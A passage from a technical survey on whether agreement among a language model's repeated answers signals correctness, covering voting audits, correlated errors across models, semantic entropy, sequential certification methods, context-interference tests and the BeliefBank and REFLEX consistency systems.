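Ding compared $C$ and $M$ with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the cases in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement carries some information about correctness, but not much. The correlations were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). This is roughly as expected, since wrong answers can be spread over a thousand numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA.

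The largest model had the weakest correlation on both tests. The table shows the GPQA results, with the last column worked out from the others:

| Model | Mean agreement | Majority correct | Sets with agreement of 0.8 or more | Majority correct in those sets | Majority correct in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% |
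| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed at a rate of 0.8 or more in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Agreement is quite useful for GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, whose answers are 72% likely to be right when agreement is high and 38% likely when it is not. For GPT-4.1, the gap is only 17 points.

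Ding suggests that training after the initial phase, such as training on human ratings, may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate. The audit did not test this.

The audit has no record of which version of each model the runners used, or when. The runners also wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Ding therefore repeated the main comparison on 48 GPQA questions, using recorded model versions from April 2025 and drawing 20 answers to each question. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right on 48% of the questions. The rerun was too small to confirm the difference in correlation.

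### Letters, repeated errors and the answer key

A model can also repeat an answer to a multiple-choice question because it tends to pick a certain position in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, asking each with its options in the original order and in two shuffled orders, 50 times each. Shuffling cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer, by content rather than letter, on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose "D" about 15% of the time, whatever answer it stood for. With 48 questions, the accuracy figures have wide margins of error, but the changes in majority answer are hard to explain if agreement reflects only knowledge of the subject.

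The overlap between runners shows whether confident errors were bad luck in sampling. Ding called a result confidently wrong if agreement was at least 0.8 and at most 30% of the answers were correct. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of its GPQA questions for every runner who asked them, and on 50% for at least one runner. On two questions whose key is "B", every runner's majority answer was "C", across different models and prompts. "Every runner" often means just two or three people, but each had drawn 50 answers. More sampling would not have fixed these errors. (On AIME, the confident errors were often spread over different numbers.)

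The 48% error rate is probably a little too high, because some of the errors may be in the answer key. Ding found a minority of GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or had a doubtful key, including one where the models consistently gave an answer that differed from the key. Ding did not estimate how much these questions raised the error rate.

### Saving samples and choosing a model

Agreement was more useful for reducing the number of answers sampled. Ding used the stored answers to simulate a program that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. It needed 19.8 answers per question on average, 60% fewer than the full 50, and made no more errors than the full vote. This works because the program only has to predict the result of the full vote, and early agreement predicts that well whether or not the result is correct.

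Passing difficult questions to a larger model worked badly. Ding simulated a rule that started with a cheap model and moved a question to a more expensive one when the repeated answers rarely agreed. At best, the rule's majority answers were right 36% of the time, compared with 34% when questions were moved at random and 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered everything. The rule sent the hardest questions to GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate on them, though its repeated answers agreed more often.

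### The same wrong answers from another company's models

Ding tested whether the pattern was specific to OpenAI's models by asking three of Anthropic's Claude models 48 GPQA questions, ten times each. Opus 4.7, the largest, had an agreement of 0.8 or more on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 gave majority answers that were right more often overall (63% against 58%), and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding treats this comparison as exploratory because ten answers per question is few and there was no control over the randomness of the models' word choice.

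Ding then looked at the 46 questions that GPT-4.1 had also answered. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them, and they chose the same wrong option on 10. Chance would produce about five matches, after allowing for the options each model tends to pick when it is wrong. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 shared errors, and chance would again produce about five. Opus matched GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12, too few to rule out chance.

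All four models missed six of the 46 questions. On one of these, the answer key lists "B" and every model chose "D". This could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the key, and the models' answers alone are not enough to tell which. The overlap does suggest that using a second company's model provides a less independent check than it appears to.

### Models that reason before answering

Ding's main audit covers models from before late 2025 that were not built to reason at length before answering. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains from voting level off early on more recent models and sometimes reverse with many samples.

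Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied what reasoning does to the errors themselves. The main comparison used Qwen3, an open model from 2025 whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing anything else in the model. With other models included, the study drew 74,944 answers to 1,171 problems, eight per model and problem. Its main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

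$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If six of eight answers are wrong, four of them "12" and two "15", the value is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47.

Turning on reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons (two sizes of Qwen3 on five tests). On MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. The increase also appeared on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it did not occur just because the problems that reasoning models still get wrong are harder.

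But the model was also wrong much less often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% with reasoning off to 14% with it on. In terms of the odds calculation for the Mill Street pharmacy, reasoning raises the starting odds that an answer is right, but repeated agreement probably adds less to them.

Althoubi also tested whether weighting the votes by other signs of confidence, such as the probability of the answer's words or the length of the reasoning, could improve the result. Across 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3, a high probability for the answer's words was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with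 errors when it was on.

These are open models of up to 32 billion parameters, well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those systems is uncertain.

### What a guarantee for the vote covers

A majority vote needs enough samples to establish which answer the model gives most often. Standard significance tests fix that number in advance. If a program instead checks the result after every answer and stops as soon as it looks convincing, it will misidentify the most common answer more often than the stated error rate allows. Anytime-valid inference methods keep their stated error rate however often the program checks and whenever it stops.

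Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, apply it to voting. The user names one answer before sampling, and the method tests whether the model gives that answer more often than any other. It works like a series of bets. The program starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each time the named answer appears, it multiplies the capital by $1+\lambda$. Each time a given rival appears, it multiplies by $1-\lambda$. After $N_r$ appearances of the named answer and $N_a$ of the rival, the capital is

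$$E = (1+\lambda)^{N_r}(1-\lambda)^{N_a}$$

If the named answer is really no more common than the rival, these bets do not make money on average, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality says that the capital will ever reach 60 with a probability of at most 1 in 60. CITE needs a capital of 60 against the strongest rival so far for an overall error rate of 5%, because it splits that 5% equally between three ways of going wrong. With a stake of 0.5, a lead of 14 to 4 after 20 answers gives a capital of 18, which is not enough. A lead of 21 to 6 after 30 answers gives 78, which is. (The actual method averages over several stakes.)

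The samples might also have missed a popular answer. After 30 samples, CITE puts the probability of any unseen answer below about 18%, and it certifies the named answer only if that answer's probability is demonstrably above this limit.

On a set of emergency-room cases, CITE certified an answer from the open model Qwen3-30B at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average. Ota and colleagues state that the certificate concerns the model's distribution of answers and is separate from correctness. A hospital that used it would know which triage decision the model was most likely to give, but would still need other evidence that the decision was right.

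Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, set a stricter condition, that the model would give the answer in more than half of all attempts. Their method doesn't require anyone to name the answer in advance, and it uses a second model's quality scores to help set the stakes. They point out that if a model is confidently mistaken, the method will quickly certify the wrong answer. In their test of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on MATH-500 with up to 512 samples per problem, their method certified an answer on 65.2% of the problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. CITE certified an answer on 85.8% of the problems, and 83.7% of those were correct. About one in six of CITE's certified answers was wrong, even though its promised 5% error rate may have held.

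When Singh and Chowdhury's method was limited to 24 samples instead of 512, 99.2% of the answers it certified were correct. With so few samples, it can certify an answer only if the vote is lopsided. The high accuracy of lopsided votes on this test fits Wang and colleagues' original observation on GSM8K, but Ding's results for GPT-4.1 show that the pattern does not hold for every model and test.

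A certificate for one question is also weak evidence about the model in general. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) used a trial batch to choose Claude Haiku 4.5's leading answer to each AIME problem, then drew fresh samples. On average, the model repeated the chosen answer in only about 42% of them, yet a standard test certified a majority on 24% of the problems. Those certificates can be valid for the individual problems, but they would be misleading evidence that the model usually has a majority answer on AIME. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that the best way to test that broader claim with a fixed number of samples is to draw one from each of many problems, because repeated answers to the same problem add little information about the rest.

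A guarantee about correctness requires gold labels. Li and Long provide one that stays valid even if an engineer tries several numbers of votes and picks the one that does best on the labelled problems. Ordinary error bars do not account for that choice. In repeated trials with 150 labelled problems, those meant to fail 5% of the time failed in up to 22.5% of cases. Using 659 labelled problems from GSM8K, Li and Long guaranteed with 95% confidence that a five-answer vote by GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate of at most 10.9%. On 660 held-out problems, the error rate was 3.9%.

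## Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Counting votes is simple when the answers are letters or numbers. When a model writes sentences, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but a program that compares the text counts them as two. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured agreement between meanings instead. Their score extends the idea of self-consistency to free text, and it shares the main weakness of a majority vote, because it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. (Self-consistency still means agreement among repeated answers to one question, except where this section describes another kind.)

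### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and had a language model, GPT-3.5, compare them. If two answers implied each other, given the question, the program put them in the same cluster. It then computed the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

$P(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls in cluster $c$. The full method calculates it from the probabilities of the model's words. If those are not available, the share of answers in each cluster works about as well.

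Suppose 15 answers fall into clusters of 8, 4 and 3. The shares are 0.533, 0.267 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.335 + 0.353 + 0.322 = 1.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all 15 answers mean the same thing, they form one cluster with a share of 1. The entropy is then zero (because ln 1 = 0), whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors that vary between samples. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The program sometimes clustered answers incorrectly. For the launch date of a television service, it put "1 October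 1998" and "1998" in separate clusters and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues said their method does not cover consistent errors, such as a misconception learned from the training data. They did not measure how common those errors were.

### How common repeated errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most probable next word, then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if the other 15 all had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if they didn't.

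This definition is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would give it in all 15 random samples only 46% of the time. The number of errors that meet the definition also depends on how much randomness the tester allows, and Tan and colleagues used a fairly low setting.

They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and quiz questions (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

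A repeated error can be a default guess as well as a falsehood that the model memorised. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) asked models about obscure people with fixed templates such as "What is X's occupation?". A model that has no information about the person sometimes confidently repeats the most common answer for the template, such as "politician".

### Other detectors on the same errors

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and subject, one in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and one in which every wrong answer was an inconsistent error. The two sets matched in their numbers of right and wrong answers, so a detector that needs training had the same amount of data from each.

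They tested four kinds of detector:

- Semantic entropy.
- The average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.
- Self-evaluation, in which the model reads its own answer and the score is the probability that it labels the answer "True".
- A probe trained on the model's activations, with right and wrong answers as examples.

The table averages their AUROC figures over four models and both subjects, with the range in brackets:

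| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Word probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| Self-evaluation | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe, trained on the other subject | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
| Probe, trained on the same subject | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

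Semantic entropy was almost certain to do badly here, since Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by nearly the same property that it measures. Its score can even fall below 0.5, because some right answers vary a little while the selected wrong ones hardly vary at all. The other rows are more informative. Word probability was only slightly better than guessing, so the models wrote their repeated errors about as confidently as their correct answers. Self-evaluation and probes still had some signal, but both did worse than on inconsistent errors for every model and subject.

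An AUROC computed over all errors can hide this problem. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its value for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of its values for each kind. With the figures in the table, semantic entropy would score 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent, and 0.67 if half were. A detector's AUROC could therefore fall as models improve, just because the errors it is good at finding become a smaller share of the total.

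Chauhan found some support for this. On TriviaQA, the best agreement-based score had an AUROC of 0.81 for the small Llama-3-8B, but only 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, the pattern reversed, with 0.67 for Llama and 0.77 to 0.79 for the two larger models. The mixture of errors probably depends on the questions as much as on the model.

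Chauhan sorted errors by whether the answer was repeated across samples and whether its words had a high probability. Under this scheme, checking agreement between samples misses repeated errors, checking word probability misses high-probability errors, and only an outside judge with different training can catch errors that are both. But outside judges helped little on the larger models. The best outside judge of GPT-4o's TriviaQA answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an AUROC of 0.65, slightly below the 0.68 GPT-4o got when judging itself.

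Every method did badly on 500 questions that have no answer. Each of the three models confidently made up answers to between 88% and 93% of them. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores that Chauhan tried had an AUROC below 0.5. Self-evaluation fell to 0.33, which means that GPT-4o usually rated its made-up answers as more likely to be true than its few acceptable responses. A probe on an early layer of Llama-3-8B reached 0.63, while one on the last layer was no better than chance. Chauhan recommends screening out such questions before any scoring, which seems sensible because no combination of the scores did much better.

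### Reading the answer with a second model

Tan and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses the activations of another model. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on its activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines this with the estimate from the first model's own probe:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

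The program chooses $\lambda$, a weight between 0 and 1, by trying 21 values on separate labelled data. The second model reads each answer once without writing anything, which takes much less compute than drawing 10 or 20 further answers to compare.

Using the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other subject, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same subject. Detection improved for all four models on both subjects, but self-consistent errors remained harder to detect than errors that varied between samples.

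Tan and colleagues wanted a second model because they expected it to make different mistakes. Their comparison of second models suggests that its knowledge matters at least as much. They tested four on the SciQ answers of Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors:

| Second model | Same family as the first? | Second model's probe alone | Both probes | Best weight for the second model |
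|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | yes | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

A model from another family did slightly better at each size, but size made a bigger difference. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the program did not use the first model's activations, and it still did better than with either small model. These results cover one model on one subject, so the gaps of about 0.01 between families could easily be noise.

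With a weight of 1, a probe of this kind could check a commercial model whose activations are hidden, because the second model needs only the text of an answer. But every version needs labelled answers for training, so an engineer who has none for a subject must use a probe trained on other data, which may not work on that subject.

### Do different models repeat the same errors?

The case for using a second model rested on one finding, that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. This seems to contradict other studies, which find that models often choose the same wrong answer, as Ding found for GPT-4.1 and two Claude models.

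The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

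These figures have different denominators, so both can be true of the same two models. Suppose model A repeats an error on 100 questions, and model B gets 40 of them wrong. On 24 of those 40, B gives the same wrong answer as A, and on 10 of the 24 it does so in every sample. B then agrees with A on 60% of the questions that both get wrong (24 of 40), which is Kim and colleagues' measure. But B consistently repeats only 10% of A's errors (10 of 100), which is Tan and colleagues' measure.

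In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a third denominator, the cases in which at least one of the two models is wrong. If two models each get 30% of questions wrong independently, both are wrong on 9% and at least one is wrong on 51%. Even if they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of their shared failures, identical errors occur on 5.4% of all questions, which is only about 11% of the cases in which at least one model is wrong.

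The right denominator depends on how an engineer uses the second model. If the engineer uses it to flag the first model's errors, the important number is the share of those errors it repeats, which can be low. If the two models already agree and the engineer wants to know how far to trust them, the only errors that remain are ones they share, so how often the models give the same wrong answer when both fail matters a great deal.

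The answer format also affects how often wrong answers match. A multiple-choice question leaves few ways to be wrong, and a well-written wrong option is meant to be tempting. In Althoubi's tests of the two sizes of Qwen3, two wrong answers from the same model to the same problem were identical 10 to 26% of the time on AIME's open-ended problems and 59 to 77% of the time on two multiple-choice tests.

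Open and multiple-choice questions also expose different errors. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) reports that when three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered an open question wrongly, they picked the right option 52 to 60% of the time in a multiple-choice version. So a multiple-choice test misses many of the errors that open questions reveal, though it probably catches a larger share of the errors where one of the wrong options is tempting.

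Errors can still match in free text, though. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models referred to software components that do not exist. For an average pair of models, about 44% of the modules that either invented were invented by both. For other kinds of invented name, the overlap was about 16%. Several models may invent the same plausible name if it is easy to guess.

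Changing the formal language of the answer reduced the overlap in errors only a little. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were equivalent in 25% of pairs on one test and 10% on another. When the two were in different languages, the figures were 22% and 6%.

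Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This counts against relying on Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, which comes from one pair of models from 2024. Replacing the second model with a better one may add knowledge but make its errors less independent of the first model's. One pair of models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Shared errors can reveal that web pages were copied, and by the same reasoning, this many shared errors suggest that the two models have a common origin.

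Tieman and Markou looked for a way to identify in advance which models make more independent errors. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them, first separately and then in pairs. Compressing two texts together saves space if they share patterns. After correcting for how often each text used each character, they compared the savings with the models' shared errors on ten other tests. They also adjusted for wrong options that most models tend to choose.

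Pairs of models with the most similar text patterns averaged 0.167 for agreement in their errors, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference by itself (0.141 against 0.139). Choosing models with different text patterns may therefore reduce shared errors, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

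Adding more models does not solve the problem either. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Changing the context instead of resampling

Repeated sampling holds the prompt fixed, so it cannot show whether an answer depends on how the question is asked. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that over half the results on some tests, including the medical test Med-HALT, were inconsistent when the prompt changed. They also concluded that existing error detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. A stricter consistency test changes the context around the question and checks whether the answer stays the same.

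In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer after reading that several other agents favoured Jacob Palis.

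To predict which answers would survive, Xu and colleagues tested what the model knew about related facts. They built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight neighbouring facts each, such as other events in the same person's career. If $p^*$ is the share of correct answers to the main question and $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the shares for its $m$ neighbours, the score is

$$S = p^* \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

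Suppose the model always answers the main question correctly and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The product of the four is 0.36, and the score is its fourth root, 0.77. Self-consistency alone would give the answer a perfect score.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the perfectly consistent answers by this score and compared the top and bottom 35%. With a single piece of interference from other agents, accuracy fell as follows:

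| Model | Fall for answers with high scores | Fall for answers with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

The score only roughly separates sturdier answers from more fragile ones. When every other agent in the conversation gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 81% for answers with high scores and 62% for those with low scores. Accuracy was noticeably higher in both groups if a single agent gave the right answer. Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn also reduced the loss of accuracy in nearly every test, whereas telling it to reason step by step sometimes increased the loss.

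This test finds fragile correct answers but not repeated errors, because Xu and colleagues tested only answers they already knew to be correct. A repeated error would score zero, since $p^*$ would be zero, but calculating that score requires the gold label, which would already expose the error. Resistance to pressure isn't a sign of truth either. Xu and colleagues also trained a model to retain newly learned facts in misleading contexts, and they warn that the same training could protect false beliefs from correction.

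Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, designed a test that needs no gold labels. They put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that musicians can release an EP at any point in their careers. They drew 30 answers to the original question and 30 with such sentences in front, then measured the distance between the two distributions of answers. Their score, cross-contextual consistency, is 1 minus that distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

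The added sentences did not systematically raise or lower accuracy in a check on 26 models, so any movement should mainly reflect how firmly a model holds its answer. The table gives average AUROC over 16 models:

| Test | Agreement among repeated answers | Agreement across paraphrases | Cross-contextual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
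| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

The new score ranked first on all six tests, beating repeated answers by 0.015 to 0.079. It improved calibration more. On SimpleQA, the average gap between the score and the share of correct answers fell from 39 to 17 percentage points.

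This test can catch some repeated errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 30 times to the plain question but changes it after an irrelevant sentence, the score drops and reveals the weakness. The averages combine errors of both kinds, so they don't show how often this happens. An error that survives the added sentences gets the same high score as a firmly held truth. (By definition, so does a model that guesses in the same proportions with and without them.)

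Wu and colleagues plotted each question by its average accuracy and average score across the 16 models, and labelled the many questions with low accuracy but stable answers "biased". The school statistics test had a clear cluster of these, probably because certain concepts lead many models to the same misconception. The score also did worst on this test, with an AUROC of 0.597. Wu and colleagues needed the answer key to identify the cluster.

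In medicine, consistency may be a warning sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models applied a concept the same way across related prompts, such as when producing an answer and when evaluating one. In a medical case study, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians confirmed, even after controlling for the models' scores on standard tests.

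## REFLEX: a graph of beliefs checked for contradictions

If a model repeats an error in every sample, asking the same question again won't reveal it, but comparing the answer with the model's answers to other questions might. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question-answering system that called oxygen colourless and then gave its colour as blue. The system also answered that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. In this section, self-consistency means that different statements fit together logically, not that repeated answers to one question match.

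### BeliefBank: rules from outside the model

BeliefBank is a store of a model's yes-or-no answers about 85 animals and plants. The weight of each answer is the model's confidence in it. Kassner and colleagues linked the answers with 2,612 rules, such as "a dog has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". They took most of the rules from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts, and removed the incorrect ones by hand. When the stored answers break a rule, a program called a constraint solver searches for the repair with the lowest total penalty. Changing an answer adds that answer's weight to the penalty, and leaving a rule broken adds the rule's weight.

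The model believed, for example, that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver dropped "vertebrate" because the model also believed that a pine is a tree, so dropping "plant" would have broken more rules. Weighing rules this way can also introduce errors. The model correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because several weak rules, based on traits such as having a tail and catching mice, together outweighed a strong rule on the other side.

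The repairs raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%, and raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 69.3 to 85.8. The unaided model accepted nearly all the true statements, but only about 54% of what it accepted was true. For example, it accepted "A poodle is a bathroom". Rules that mark statements as incompatible are well suited to removing such errors. The test also favoured the rules, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and then used the same rules to infer labels for the rest.

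### How REFLEX builds its graph

Writing rules by hand is slow and covers few subjects. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, therefore had the model write them. Their system, REFLEX, answers a multiple-choice question in six steps:

1. Turn each option into a statement. For "Which animal gives live birth?", these might be "Giraffes give live birth" and "Spiders give live birth".
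2. Ask the model for statements that would together imply each option, such as "Mammals give live birth" and "A giraffe is a mammal". Then ask for reasons for those reasons, up to five levels down. This is backward chaining, because it starts from the conclusion.
3. Write the negation of every statement and collect reasons for that too.
4. Ask the model whether each statement is true, and whether each set of reasons implies its conclusion. Convert its confidence into weights.
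5. Add fixed constraints. Exactly one of a statement and its negation should be true, at least one option must be true, and preferably only one.
6. Find the set of true and false labels with the lowest total cost.

If $c_s$ is the weight of a belief and $c_r$ the weight of a rule or constraint, the cost is

$$\sum_{\text{flipped beliefs}} c_s + \sum_{\text{broken rules}} c_r$$

This is a weighted MaxSAT problem. REFLEX then deletes any rule that the chosen labels still break, which leaves a graph with no contradictions. It takes its answer from that graph.

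The graphs have more than 350 nodes on average. Solving one takes less than a millisecond, but building it takes about ten seconds if the queries to the model run in parallel, and several minutes if they run one at a time.

### One graph, two outcomes

Suppose the model believes all four statements about giraffes and spiders, with these weights:

- "Giraffes give live birth": 0.60
- "Spiders give live birth": 0.70
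- "Mammals give live birth": 0.90
- "A giraffe is a mammal": 0.90

The rule that the last two statements imply the first has a weight of 0.71, and the constraint that only one option is true has a weight of 0.98. (The example leaves out negated statements and an adjustment for rules at the edge of the graph.) The model assigns a higher confidence to the wrong option, "spider", than to the right one, so it would answer "spider" without the graph.

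| Repair | Cost with a rule weight of 0.71 | Cost with a rule weight of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all four beliefs | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Drop "Spiders give live birth" | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| Drop "Giraffes give live birth" and break the rule | 0.60 + 0.71 = 1.31 | **0.60 + 0.03 = 0.63** |
| Drop "Giraffes give live birth" and "A giraffe is a mammal" | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With the strong rule, the repair with the lowest penalty drops the false belief about spiders, but with the weak rule it drops the true belief about giraffes. REFLEX then deletes the broken rule. The final graph contains the beliefs that mammals give live birth, that a giraffe is a mammal and that giraffes do not give live birth. It counts as free of contradictions because no remaining rule connects the three.

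A small change in the model's confidence is enough to produce this difference. REFLEX rescales raw scores, which tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Under the published settings, a rule with a raw score of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.71, and one with a raw score of 0.90 gets 0.03. A belief with a raw score of 0.90 gets 0.41. Kassner and colleagues tuned nine such settings on a separate set of questions.

The costs can also be interpreted probabilistically, with each set of labels having a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. With the weak rule, the wrong answer's cost is 0.07 lower than the right one's, so it is only about 7% more probable. The solver returns the lowest-cost set of labels but doesn't report this difference.

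### More consistent, equally accurate

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX with Entailer, a model with 11 billion parameters that its developers had trained to answer questions and generate reasons. They measured consistency as

$$1 - \frac{\text{rules with believed premises and a rejected conclusion}}{\text{rules with believed premises}}$$

If a system believes the premises of 50 rules and rejects five of the conclusions, its consistency is 90%. The three tests mostly contain questions that need several steps of reasoning:

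| Test | Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Some gain was almost certain, because the solver minimises a weighted count of the violations used to measure consistency. Accuracy is the more independent test, and on new questions it changed by at most one percentage point, or about five questions. It had risen more on the questions used for tuning, from 78.6% to 81.8%.

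Accuracy can stay flat because a contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong but not which one. In one question, the model believed that heating ice melts it and that melting leaves a puddle, but rejected the statement that heating ice leaves a puddle. The solver correctly changed the rejected statement to true. In another, the model believed that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. It correctly rejected the statement that deltas could always provide fresh water, but the solver changed that statement to true. The two conflicts have the same structure, and both repairs raise the consistency score. Many other repairs probably affect only statements deep in the graph and don't change the answer.

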